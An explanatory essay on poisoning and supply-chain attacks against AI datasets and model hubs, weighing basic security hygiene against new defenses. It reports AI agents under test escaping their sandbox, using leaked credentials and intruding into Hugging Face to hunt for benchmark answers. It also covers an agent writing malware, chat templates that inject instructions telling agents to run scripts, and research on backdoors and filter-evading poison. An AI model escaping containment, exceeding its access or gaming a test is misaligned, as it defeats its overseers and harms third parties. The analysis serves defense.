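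An outsider can check a reproducible software build by repeating it, since a different result reveals tampering. This check doesn't work for training, where an honest repeat also gives a different result. If an attacker controlled a company's training machines and produced a model with a backdoor, the official system would sign a statement of how it made the model, and nobody could disprove the statement by training the model again. Users would have to trust whoever signed it. The ChainDrop attacker also obtained valid attestations for malicious packages, but anyone could at least read the added files in keyv's repository.

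Non-determinism complicates checking models more than checking datasets. A dataset is a fixed set of files, and Cesarano and Monperrus mention existing tools that pin it to an exact snapshot, so a developer can still confirm which dataset they downloaded. Confirming what training did with it is much harder. Cesarano and Monperrus also suggest that outsiders repeat and compare the predictable steps, such as data preparation, and use special methods only for training.

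Their next reason is behavioral coupling, which means that parts of an AI system depend on each other in ways no dependency list records. For example, developers often fine-tune a model by leaving its weights unchanged and training a small file of extra weights, called an adapter. The adapter works only with the exact model it was trained on. If someone loads it onto a newer version, the behavior is undefined, and no package manager checks for the mismatch.

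Such faults are often silent. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a system that looks up documents before it answers. Within two weeks, its operators rebuild the document index, tighten a safety filter and edit the model's standing instructions. The answers get worse, but the system still responds quickly and reports no errors, so the operators may not notice until they have received many complaints. Even then, they can't easily tell which change caused the decline.

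The same reasoning applies to poisoned data. The teapot records can work in one model but not another, so a curator who tests a dataset on one model can't promise it is safe for all models.

The last reason is multi-parent lineage, which means that a model can inherit from several others at once. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, so the small model depends on both the larger model and the prompts sent to the larger one. In merging, a developer averages the weights of several finished models without further training. If someone merges the teapot model with another and uses the result to write answers for a new instruction dataset, that dataset will contain none of the 50 teapot records, but a full account of its origins would have to include them.

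In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified more than 1,000 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images. The Observatory recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible. Nobody could do this automatically, because no software kept a record connecting the dataset to those models.

Lineage is the weakest of the three reasons for treating AI as a special case. Ordinary programs have many dependencies, as Cesarano and Monperrus's own count of 11,508 packages shows, although they describe software as having one parent at each step. The LAION case is also a good argument for the linked records that Maruseac wants to build. A stronger contrast is that developers can often reconstruct how they built a program by building it again, while the history of a training run is lost if nobody recorded it. This is another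 reason to start keeping records early.

Cesarano and Monperrus still support provenance but want new kinds of it, including signed statements that reveal a model's ancestry without exposing trade secrets, since companies have commercial and legal reasons to keep their training data private. They would also label each answer with the version of every component that produced it, and watch for statistical changes in the answers. This monitoring should help with gradual faults but would probably miss the teapot backdoor, because so few answers would change.

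### Secure the code and credentials first

A poisoned record has to survive filtering and training before it can affect anyone, but someone who steals a curator's access token can replace the whole dataset the same day.

Dylan Ayrey works at Truffle Security, which makes a scanner for leaked passwords and keys. Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* describes running the scanner on about 815,000 public dataset repositories. It found 221,303 working credentials, including 787 Hugging Face tokens, of which 237 allowed their holder to change files on the hub. Ayrey calls such tokens "the exact keys an attacker would need" for poisoning. Anyone who found one could publish a poisoned dataset under the real owner's name, without the 14 months Jia Tan spent earning that kind of access to xz.

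Some owners had uploaded their own tokens by accident, but most of the tokens Ayrey could trace had leaked elsewhere and ended up in datasets that other people collected from the web. The datasets also contained 349 working GitHub tokens, 110 of which could publish packages, so carelessness with data can put software at risk too.

Ayrey advises scanning datasets for credentials before publishing or training on them, and canceling any key that has ever been public. Canceling a key disables every copy at once, however far it has spread. For example, one key that somebody pasted into a ChatGPT conversation turned up in 1,131 datasets, and its owner could still disable it everywhere. Poisoned records that had spread as widely could not all be disabled in one step.

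Truffle Security has a commercial interest in this advice, but following it takes little effort. Getting people to do so is harder. Hugging Face already runs the company's scanner on public uploads and emails the owner when it finds a working key, but Ayrey says many keys were still active because nobody had acted on the warning.

The other urgent risk is code that runs when someone opens a dataset. In July 2026 a malicious dataset ran code on Hugging Face's servers, in an intrusion that OpenAI later traced to its own models. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a commentary for security staff, concludes that the lasting lessons are old ones: isolate whatever executes code, and watch the credentials that let an intruder move further. In the trade article *Hugging Face Hacked*, Chizhik (2026) makes the same point about loaders, arguing that anyone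 who processes outside data is running an execution environment and needs the controls that software teams put on their automated build systems.

Gal Nagli of the security company Wiz had made the general argument in January 2025, after Wiz found a DeepSeek database of chat records open to the internet. He wrote that "the real dangers often come from basic risks", as quoted in TechRepublic's *DeepSeek Locked Down Public Database Access That Exposed Chat History*. An exposed database poses a different problem from a shared dataset, so his remark supports addressing basic risks first more than it supports any particular defense.

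None of these researchers dismisses poisoning, and Ayrey cites it as a reason to worry about leaked tokens. They argue that the basic weaknesses are already exploitable and that people know how to fix them. But good control of credentials would not have stopped Jia Tan or right9ctrl, because the maintainers themselves gave them publishing rights. Nor would it protect a careful curator who unknowingly copied poisoned records from someone else's collection.

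### Where they agree

Supporters of extension and supporters of new defenses both say that nobody can find a backdoor by reading a model's weights, and both want fixed versions and better records of origin. Chaudhuri and colleagues ask for a permanent identifier for every version of a dataset. Cesarano and Monperrus ask for an AI equivalent of the lockfile, which sets the exact version of each dependency in a software project.

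A valid signature also doesn't prove that the contents are safe. The agencies behind the NSA guidance recommend content credentials, a signed history attached to a media file, but note that these can't show whether the content is true. In *Same same but also different*, a Google Cloud article that restates the company's case, Chuvakin (2025) says existing security measures should adapt readily to AI. He also warns against copying software's risk models unchanged, because data is harder to track than code and AI models are opaque.

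In practice the proposals overlap. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) recommends provenance records, dataset signing, poisoning scans and private tests against an attacker who can influence training data. It also recommends sandboxed loaders, which run in isolation from the rest of the machine, to protect against malicious code in downloads. It warns that defenses aimed at single weak points rarely combine into complete protection, so a developer with limited time still has to choose where to begin.

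### The factual questions that divide them

The best place to begin depends on five questions that evidence can help to answer.

1. **How have attackers actually used dataset hubs?** If they have mostly relied on loaders and stolen tokens, that favors the basics-first view. A lack of known poisonings would be weaker evidence, since a well-made backdoor might go unnoticed.

2. **Can a scan find poisoned examples before training?** The agencies recommend searching for statistically unusual records, and adding clean data to outnumber any that remain. Both would fail if poisoned records can look ordinary and a small number is enough whatever the size of the dataset.

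3. **Would checking the publisher stop the likely attackers?** A signature can expose an impostor or a file that changed on the way. It does nothing about a trusted curator who turns malicious or makes an honest mistake, so its value depends on which of these is common.

4. **How closely can anyone repeat the work?** If outsiders can rebuild a dataset from its sources and get the same files, they can check the curator's part much as they would check a package. For training, the question is whether two models can be similar enough to rule out tampering without being identical.

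5. **Would anyone notice a bad dataset, and could they withdraw it?** The agencies suggest that a sudden change in a model's performance probably means an attack, and a slow one probably means that the world has changed since training. A backdoor that waits for its trigger might cause neither. Even after somebody discovers one, removing the dataset from the hub leaves the models already trained on it as they were.

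## How dataset and model hubs have been attacked so far

If the basics-first view is right, attacks on hubs should resemble attacks on package registries, in which malicious code runs on someone's machine and the attacker uses stolen credentials to gain further access. The attacks that companies and security researchers documented in 2026 fit that description closely. The most serious one began with a malicious dataset that could do harm even if nobody trained a model on it.

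### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

When someone uploads a dataset, Hugging Face's servers open it automatically, for example to show a preview on the dataset's web page. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how an intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on one of these servers, a processing worker. The intruder then took control of the machine the worker ran on, collected credentials for the company's cloud services, and moved into several internal clusters (groups of machines that work together) over a weekend.

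Hugging Face could see that AI agents were carrying out the intrusion, but it did not know whose they were. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that they were its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. OpenAI had been testing them on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can exploit software flaws, and had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were looking for the answers to the test and inferred that Hugging Face might have them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a fuller account from August, attributes most of the intrusion to the unreleased model.

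The agents were supposed to have no internet access. They could install software packages, but only from a server that fetched them from public registries and kept copies. They found a previously unknown flaw in that server, used it to reach the internet, and then entered Hugging Face through a system for sharing datasets.

Leaked credentials played a part in the Hugging Face attack. According to OpenAI's August account, on 10 July an agent recovered 14 Hugging Face credentials that had been publicly exposed online. All 14 allowed their holder to change files, and with them the agents could act as established users of the hub. The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers the next day.

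Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had tampered with public models or datasets, and it confirmed that its own published packages were clean. However, OpenAI later reported that some agents had copied private test data into a public dataset. *Dead Drops in Public* (2026), an analysis by the security company HiddenLayer, describes two public repositories where the agents stored their tools and stolen files. So the agents wrote to the public part of the hub, but none of these accounts mentions altered training examples.

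HiddenLayer also points out that the tools were far more capable than a search for test answers required, and would have suited an intruder with much broader aims. With those tools and 14 working credentials, the agents could presumably have rewritten some public datasets. As far as anyone can tell, they left the training data alone, probably more because of what they wanted than because of how well Hugging Face had protected it.

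### Code that runs when someone loads a dataset

Hugging Face had already closed the most obvious way for a dataset to run code. A dataset repository could once include a loading script, a Python program that downloaded, unpacked and arranged the records. The script ran on the user's computer with the user's permissions, so it carried much the same risk as an npm installation script. Hugging Face first made users opt in to running these scripts, then dropped support for them in version 4.0 of its `datasets` library, released in July 2025. The library now reads standard file formats with its own code.

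This rule was stricter than npm's later block on installation scripts, which developers can override. As with npm, people who still use old versions of the tool remain exposed to the original risk.

The July 2026 intrusion exploited two flaws that the 2025 change had left open. According to Elastic's summary of the technical timeline that Hugging Face published on 27 July, both were in a loader that followed a dataset's configuration. One let the intruder read files that the worker should have kept private, and the other let the intruder run commands. Hugging Face's first disclosure had called one of the flaws a "remote-code dataset loader", which sounds like an old-style script.

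An attacker can use a dataset to compromise a machine even if the dataset contains nothing its users would recognize as a program. The loader has to interpret file formats and settings that the attacker chose, and a mistake in how it does so can give the attacker access to the machine. Software developers know this problem well from programs that open documents and images.

Hugging Face says it closed both paths, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It also tightened the controls on its clusters and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. On the basics-first view, standard software repairs like these are the ones a hub most needs. They would not affect the 50 teapot records, which any loader would read without trouble.

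### Malware inside shared models

Most of the other attacks documented in 2026 used models, and they borrowed many techniques from package malware. The closest copy of typosquatting appeared in May. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter release and copied its description almost word for word. Its `loader.py` file fetched and ran a program that stole passwords and other secrets from Windows machines. The repository was among the most popular on the hub at the time, with over 200,000 recorded downloads. The number of infections could be far lower, because the malware started only if the user ran one of the files.

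In November an AI agent tried something similar. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarizes an investigation by JFrog, a software security company. On the 24th, a new account published what looked like a tuned version of Llama 3.2, a small open model. The files contained a credential stealer instead of weights. Hugging Face no longer allows datasets to include loading scripts, but models can still include Python code, which runs if the user enables an option to trust it. The stealer used this method, among others. It collected keys and passwords from the user's machine and uploaded them to the attacker's Hugging Face repository.

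Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested its malware on its own machine, and the malware published the agent's secrets. They included an API key and a database password, and they showed that the agent was ARTEX, a system built for attacking computers, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog could not identify the person directing it. Five hours later, the same account uploaded another malicious model. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign that the malware had reached a real victim.

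Two days later a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the hub. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. The "victims" in the title are downloads, and the article notes that one person may download a model several times.

All five were GGUF files, the usual format for running a language model on one's own computer. Besides the weights, such a file contains a chat template, a short program that combines the user's message with any standing instructions into the text that the model reads. The user normally never sees that text. Two attackers exploited the template in different ways:

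- One published three models whose templates reacted to a certain phrase in the user's message. The template then inserted a false instruction telling an AI agent to download a script and run it.
- The other, using the name Mir2k, published two models with a Windows program for remote control attached after the weights, where the software that loads a model does not look. The template told the model to begin every answer with a command. If the user ran the command, it unpacked the hidden program and started it.

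Mir2k's method closely resembles the older package attacks. Mir2k uploaded the models and altered their templates days later, much as flatmap-stream became malicious in its second release. Like the xz backdoor, the attack kept the hidden payload separate from the code that unpacked it. Mir2k altered the templates on the day of the scan, so many people who downloaded those two models may have received the hidden program without the command that starts it.

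The phrase in the other attacker's templates is a trigger, like "purple teapot", but the attacker did not have to train anything to create it. Anyone who opens the template can read both the phrase and the false instruction. Düzgün's own tool, which the article promotes, can rebuild the file with a clean template and unchanged weights. A model that has learned to quack from 50 teapot records is harder to repair, because the link between the phrase and the quacking is in the weights.

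Five models in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000, but the rate of malicious models on Hugging Face could not be measured this way, because the scan looked only for suspicious templates and hidden data in files that were still online. The repositories that JFrog had reported were already offline, and the scan could not have found a backdoor that a model had learned in training. It also covered only models, so it can't be used to estimate the rate for datasets.

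Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a German trade article. One of the files was still available that day on Ollama, another model-sharing service, where its page showed 173 downloads.

Satou (2026), in *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend*, describes a malicious npm package whose operator kept malware on Hugging Face for the package to fetch. By April 2026, the operator was also using private datasets there to store stolen data.

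### The missing cases of poisoned data

None of these attackers tried to change what a model learns, so none of the incidents is a confirmed case of someone deliberately poisoning a shared instruction or preference dataset through its records. In the closest case, *I poisoned a Hugging Face dataset* claims that a deliberately poisoned dataset stayed online for six months, but the dataset is gone, so outsiders cannot easily check this.

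Supporters of the basics-first view could take this as a sign that poisoning is rare. The strength of that inference depends on how likely a poisoning is to be discovered.

To work, malware has to act on a machine, for example by starting programs, opening files or contacting other computers, and these actions can expose it. The xz backdoor slowed down logins, and the event-stream attack produced a warning in another tool. The July intruders left enough evidence for Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* to replay 17,613 of their actions and for HiddenLayer to recover 510 of their files from public repositories.

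A poisoned record does none of this. The only symptom is a bad answer from a finished model, often at a different company, and the person who sees it may reasonably assume that the model made an ordinary mistake. For example, human programmers and unpoisoned models also write code with security flaws. Someone who did suspect poisoning would still have to trace the model's poorly documented datasets.

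The poisoned records stay in the dataset's files as evidence, and the hub keeps a history of who changed those files. An investigator who knew the trigger could search for it years later, but would first need a reason to check the dataset.

The lack of known cases is weaker evidence against attacks when each attack is less likely to be exposed. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers had poisoned ten shared datasets, and each attack had an independent 50% chance of becoming publicly known. The chance that the public would hear of none of them would be 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, so the lack of known cases would be strong evidence against ten such attacks. If the chance of exposure were only 2% each, the chance of hearing of none would be 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, and the lack of known cases would be very weak evidence against ten attacks. It would be stronger evidence against a hundred attacks, since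 the chance of hearing of none would fall to about 13%.

Nobody knows how likely a poisoning attack is to be discovered. If the chance is low, the record of known attacks still gives reason to doubt that poisoning is widespread, but it can hardly rule out a few careful attacks.

Known malware cases outnumber known poisonings partly because security companies look for malware. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that the company, which scans models for Hugging Face, had checked 4.47 million model versions by April 2025. Neither that effort nor Düzgün's scan searched for harmful answers in training text.

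A defender of the basics-first view can reply that attackers have little reason to poison datasets. A credential stealer produces results quickly, and its operator knows whether it worked. JFrog's agent had stolen secrets within 14 seconds, though the secrets were its own. Someone who poisons an instruction dataset must hope that a developer chooses it, that the poisoned records survive filtering, that training creates the backdoor, and that the finished model reaches people who will use the trigger. If the attack fails, the attacker may never learn which step went wrong.

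Attackers' behavior on the hub fits this reply. The July agents held credentials that could change other people's files, and the js-logger-pack operator had accounts that could publish datasets, but both used the hub for storage. This is better evidence than the lack of known poisonings because it shows what attackers chose to do when they had the access that poisoning requires. Still, these are just two cases, and the July agents were only after test answers.

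The reply also holds better for thieves than for patient attackers. Jia Tan spent more than two years on xz Utils before publishing the backdoor, and the event-stream attacker went to a lot of trouble to reach the users of one Bitcoin wallet. Someone who wanted a particular company's coding assistant to write insecure programs might accept a long wait and uncertain results if the risk of discovery were lower. As hubs close their loaders and cancel leaked tokens, the quick methods will become less reliable and the slow one more attractive.

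AI agents may also change how much effort an attack takes. HiddenLayer argues that defenders can no longer rely on their long-held assumption that effort limits attackers, because enough of what the July agents tried worked, even though most of it failed. An attacker with agents that are cheap to run could publish many poisoned datasets and need only one to succeed.

Real attackers may adopt attacks that have so far been shown only in research. Düzgün notes that in July 2025 the company Pillar Security demonstrated an attack that hides instructions in chat templates. Sixteen months later, the scan found real attackers using it.

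## Can scanning find poisoned examples?

Registry scanning, the automatic checks a registry or hub runs on uploads, works best on things with a recognizable form. Malicious code often has one, and leaked keys usually do. But a poisoned example may be an ordinary question with a slightly worse answer, and researchers have built some in which even a careful reader would find nothing wrong.

### What scanners catch in packages

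A package scanner searches code for signs that it is malicious. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) uses a list of 47 such signs, including code that runs during installation, scrambled text that a program decodes and executes, and data sent to an unfamiliar address. Legitimate packages do some of these things too. For example, a package may run a script during installation to compile part of itself. False alarms have therefore long been a problem, and the paper cites several earlier studies that found high rates of them in existing detectors.

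They then tested language models as detectors. Thirteen models classified the same 103 files from PyPI packages, 10 malicious and 93 harmless, using five prompt styles and up to three randomness settings. The models seldom missed malware, but in 51% of the combinations of model, prompt and setting, most of the flagged files were harmless. GPT-4.1, the best of the thirteen, made no mistakes under four of the five prompt styles.

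Ten malicious files are too few to show how well the best models detect malware. A detector that misses a quarter of all malware would catch all ten about 6% of the time. The test also had only nine harmless files for each malicious one, while Ryan and colleagues estimate that the ratio for packages on PyPI is about 73 to one. Suppose a detector catches 95% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless files. About two thirds of its alarms would be correct in the test, but only about a fifth would be on PyPI. Ryan and colleagues therefore recommend using language models to pick out suspicious packages for a person to review.

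In another test, the models had to name the signs of malice in packages that were all malicious. They did fairly well on code patterns and badly on signs that depend on context. They missed 29% of the commands passed to the operating system but 75% of the typosquats, since recognizing a lookalike name depends on which names are popular. They also missed 77% of the conditions that make a payload run only in certain circumstances.

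Even known malware can get past automated scanning. npm now holds each new release for 5 to 15 minutes while an automated system checks it. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September four packages containing a Shai-Hulud payload from May passed this check. The payload's hash had been public for months, so matching it would have been enough to identify the payload. Aikido, which found the packages, thinks they got through a triage queue, so npm's handling of suspicious files may have been more at fault than its detection.

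Inspection can miss malicious code, too. The xz attacker hid the payload in binary test files. The Hacker News' *8 Malicious PyPI Packages Use Python Dependencies as Keys* (2026) describes an operator who split malware between two packages and published them from two accounts. One package, mailreader, was a working mail parser with a malicious data file disguised as its settings. The other, confext, contained the code that opened the file. A scanner that examined either package alone would find little wrong.

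The payload also stayed encrypted unless the program had already loaded requests, a popular package for fetching web pages, because the malware derived its key from the name of one of that package's modules. A developer's project might well load requests first, but a scanner testing mailreader by itself would not.

A more thorough scanner can run a package the way its user would. For *Preflight*, Jandali, Sheybani and colleagues (2026) built a tool that works out which functions of a package a given program uses and has a language model write a small test that calls them. The tool runs the test in isolation and compares the behavior with that of an earlier version, if a suitable one exists. It cleared all 100 harmless packages in their trial. It detected the malware in four real attacks, but caught one of them, on a package called LiteLLM, only when the test program used the compromised part.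 Importing a package without calling its functions exposed neither of the two attacks on which they tried it.

These numbers are small. A tool that wrongly flags 3% of harmless packages would flag none of 100 about 5% of the time, and one of the four detections rested partly on network addresses that belonged to the test environment. Still, running the code in realistic conditions seems to catch much of what reading it misses. A dataset has no functions to call, so the nearest equivalent is to train a model on it and test the model, which is slower, costs more, and works only if the tester knows what to look for.

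### What scanning finds in datasets

The scans on Hugging Face look for leaked credentials and for malicious code in models, both of which can do damage without anyone training a model.

Ayrey's credential scan shows how well scanning can work on data. It covered 7.6 petabytes in 187 million files and found 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 datasets, less than 1% of the repositories scanned. The credentials included 8,557 keys to Google cloud projects, 8,594 database logins and 318 tokens that someone could use to replace software images on Docker Hub, another service for sharing software. Ayrey's article is dated 1 June 2026 but mentions the news about OpenAI and Hugging Face, which broke in July, so Ayrey must have published or revised it after that.

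Software can find leaked credentials in petabytes of text because many have a fixed format, such as a standard opening followed by a set number of characters. The scanner can then test each candidate on the service that issued it. If the service accepts a key, the key works and the match is not a false alarm, but no outside service can confirm that a row of training data is poisoned.

Scanning for credentials still has gaps. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) reports a scan of The Stack v3, a training dataset made from 224 million public GitHub repositories. Since February 2024, GitHub has by default blocked developers from uploading credentials it recognizes to public repositories, unless they override the block. This roughly halved the rate at which recognized kinds of credentials became public. But 51.8% of the credentials that still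 worked were of kinds the default block does not cover.

GitHub deliberately leaves some types of keys out of its secret scanning. Google's keys for Maps and Gemini start with the same characters, but developers are supposed to put Maps keys in public web pages, while anyone who finds a Gemini key can use it to run up a bill. A scanner can't distinguish the two from the text alone. This problem is harder with poisoned examples, because whether a row does harm can depend on the other rows around it and on the model trained on them.

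### How many poisoned examples an attacker needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker can succeed by poisoning far less than a tenth of a dataset. If an attacker had to poison a tenth, even a poor scanner would probably find some of the poisoned examples.

Their main experiment tested pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to continue text. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which began with normal text, followed by a trigger and then random characters. If the backdoor worked, the finished model would produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

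The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. So over this range, the backdoor's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. A given number of poisoned rows worked about as well with 100,000 rows of clean data as with 1,000. An experiment with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same result. The models behaved normally when the trigger was absent.

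This undercuts the NSA guidance's advice to outnumber any remaining bad records with clean ones. But the figure of 250 may not apply to every attack. The backdoors were simple, and Souly and colleagues did not check whether backdoors planted in pretraining would survive the fine-tuning that a commercial model goes through. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The poisoned documents were also long, at about 1,680 tokens each, while the basil record shown earlier has a few dozen.

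The poisoned examples were also easy for software to spot, because some were documents that turned into random characters and others were answers that helped with harmful requests. A content filter, a program that removes rows whose text looks harmful or abnormal, would have had a good chance of catching both kinds. An attacker who expects such a filter needs poison that looks normal.

### Poison with nothing visible in it

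In 2025 Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pick up a trait from data that never mentions it, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the procedure. The experimenters told one model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on those lists alone. The student sometimes became obsessed with cats too.

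A list such as 845, 778, 982 contains nothing a content filter could flag. Slight statistical patterns in the teacher model's choices must carry the trait. These patterns affect another model during training, but a human reader does not notice them.

The effect requires the teacher and student to start from the same base model, so an attacker would have to guess which model a developer will train, though this may not be hard if it is a popular open model. Dilution can also defeat the effect. In an experiment by Schrodi and colleagues, the effect almost disappeared when a quarter of the data came from a teacher without the trait.

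Researchers also disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a common way of training an adapter. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) got a related effect when they trained all of a small model's weights instead of an adapter, but in most of those runs it disappeared as training continued. This result partly supports the skeptics. An effect confined to LoRA would still reach many developers, though, because LoRA is popular.

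Other researchers have gone beyond quirks like a love of cats. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) turned subliminal learning into a poisoning attack that worked across different models and survived all 11 data-level defenses they tried, including having another model paraphrase every example. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that training data could pass a screening monitor and still make a small model misaligned (behaving in harmful ways its developers did not intend).

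*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports a similar failure with training data for agents, models that act by calling software tools. The researchers removed the visibly harmful actions from the data, but models trained on the rest were still misaligned. The researchers suspect the tendency was spread thinly through the records, perhaps in the choice and order of tools, but they could not locate it in their experiments.

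These results count against any filter that judges each row separately by its content. The researchers knew which model they were attacking or had a monitor to practice on. Real attackers may not have those advantages, although a public scanner gives anyone a monitor to practice on.

### Clean data that strengthens poison

Another way to check a suspicious batch of rows is to train a small model on it and see whether the model misbehaves. In experiments by Clarke and colleagues, however, a batch could pass this test and still plant a backdoor once someone mixed it with clean data.

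Researchers told a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only replies that were lists of numbers, so the data contained no German. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. Then they added 100,000 lists that the model had written without the German instruction, for users with other names or none. When fine-tuned on the combined data, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

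The extra training time was not the cause, since training on the poisoned lists alone for equally long still produced no German. Nor did the effect depend on hidden signals from a teacher. In another experiment, 600 poisoned rows asked for a bird and gave an obsolete American name from a book published in 1838. Training on these rows alone gave Qwen3-8B a 19th-century manner in about 8% of its answers to Michael. With 20,000 current bird names added, under other users' names, the figure was 72%. (The model that graded the answers was lenient, so the size of the jump is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.)

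The teapot dataset suggests why this happens. In its 50 poisoned records, every request is about cooking, mentions a purple teapot and gets a quack. A model trained only on these records could associate the quack with either cooking or the teapot. If the training data also includes ordinary cooking questions answered without a quack, the model learns to associate the quack with the teapot, which becomes the trigger.

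Clarke and colleagues put this into a formula for L, the fraction of the planted trait that the student shows when it meets the trigger in ordinary conversation:

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

Here nₚ is the number of poisoned rows and n꜀ is the number of clean ones. q ranges from 0, if the clean rows have nothing in common with the poisoned ones, to 1, if they are the same kind of task. The constants a and c measure how hard it is for training to tie the trait to the task (a) and to the trigger (c). c is assumed to be much larger than a, because the trigger is only a word or two and the model would have to react to it very strongly.

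With the values they chose for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the formula gives an L of 3% for the 5,000 poisoned rows alone and 76% with 100,000 clean rows of the same kind added. The measured figures were 0% and 72%. The formula is only a rough guide, since it doesn't account for why a very large number of poisoned rows sometimes worked without any clean data.

The kind of clean data added makes a great difference. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean number lists with Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, the German answers disappeared. But Alpaca had some effect in a test on misaligned behavior, where the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of prompts after training on the poisoned rows alone, 9.7% with Alpaca added, and 15.7% with closely matching clean rows added instead. Apart from an image classifier, the evidence comes from two small language models and poison that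 the experimenters made themselves, so nobody knows yet how often this would happen in a commercial mixture.

If it does happen there, a hub cannot certify a dataset by testing it on its own, much as a scanner could not judge mailreader without confext. The clean rows that activate the poison could come from someone else's dataset. Only the developer who assembles the final mixture, such as the 17 datasets behind Rufus-Air, can test the combination.

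Clarke and colleagues also found a weakness in the attack. When they deleted the names from all the rows, poisoned and clean, the rate of German answers fell to 0% in all nine settings they tried, including some where it had been above 90%. They suggest that developers could remove or standardize anything that marks a row's source, such as a template or a tag naming the model that wrote it. They have not tested this as a defense, and it would not remove a trigger that is part of the request itself, like the purple teapot.

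### Where filtering has helped

The most encouraging recent result for filters comes from *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), which builds a forecaster that examines training data and predicts how a model trained on it will misbehave. A language model uses these predictions to decide which rows to drop, and the process is repeated several times. For comparison, the paper also trains models on the unfiltered data, on a random half of it, and on data filtered by the same language model without the predictions.

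They tried this on UltraChat, a real fine-tuning dataset, and measured misalignment with a multiple-choice test covering 15 kinds of bad behavior. Three of the four models they trained picked up less misalignment after forecast-guided filtering than with any other method, and on the fourth the plain filter did equally well. UltraChat already passes the filter OpenAI applies to customers' fine-tuning data, so the new filter removed rows that ordinary moderation lets through.

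This shows that a filter can do better than searching for offensive text if it can roughly predict what a model will learn from the data. It is weaker evidence that filters can catch poisoning, because nobody is known to have planted a backdoor in UltraChat, and a multiple-choice test would not reveal one unless a question contained the trigger. The filter reduced a general drift toward bad behavior, which shows up across many rows and test questions, while a backdoor may involve only a few hundred rows and one phrase.

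Together, these studies suggest that attackers need more poisoned rows when each row is harder to spot. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents, but those were obvious. A reader could not detect the poisoned number lists, but Qwen3-8B needed about 500 of them, alongside 100,000 clean ones, and another small model needed a few thousand. These experiments used different models and different behaviors, so the comparison is rough. Examples that teach a programming assistant to write insecure code would probably fall somewhere in between, because each would look like an honest programmer's mistake.

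### An example with 250 poisoned rows

Suppose a shared dataset has 100,000 rows and 250 of them are poisoned. A curator who reads 200 rows at random has a 39% chance (1 − 0.9975²⁰⁰) of seeing at least one poisoned row. For a 95% chance, the curator would have to read about 1,200 rows. These figures assume that the curator recognizes a poisoned row on sight. If only one in ten is recognizable, the chance of spotting one among 200 rows falls to about 5%.

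Suppose a filter catches 90% of poisoned rows and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. It removes 225 poisoned rows and misses 25. It also removes about 998 clean rows, which make up more than four fifths of all the rows it removes.

This many false alarms would be a serious fault on a package registry, where each one delays a release or takes up a reviewer's time. They hardly matter in a dataset, because a developer can discard 998 good rows out of 100,000 without noticing the difference, and nobody has to review them. In this respect data is easier to defend than code. The developer could even use a much harsher filter that catches 99% of the poison and discards a fifth of the clean rows, which would leave two or three poisoned rows among about 80,000.

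The published experiments suggest that 25 rows would often be too few to still do harm, though this is uncertain. In the pretraining experiment, even 100 documents were too few. In the formula by Clarke and colleagues, with its illustrative constants, going from 250 poisoned rows to 25 would cut the strength of the backdoor from 14% to under 2%. However, Souly and colleagues mention a 2023 attack by Wan and colleagues in which 100 poisoned instruction examples made an older model treat chosen phrases as negative.

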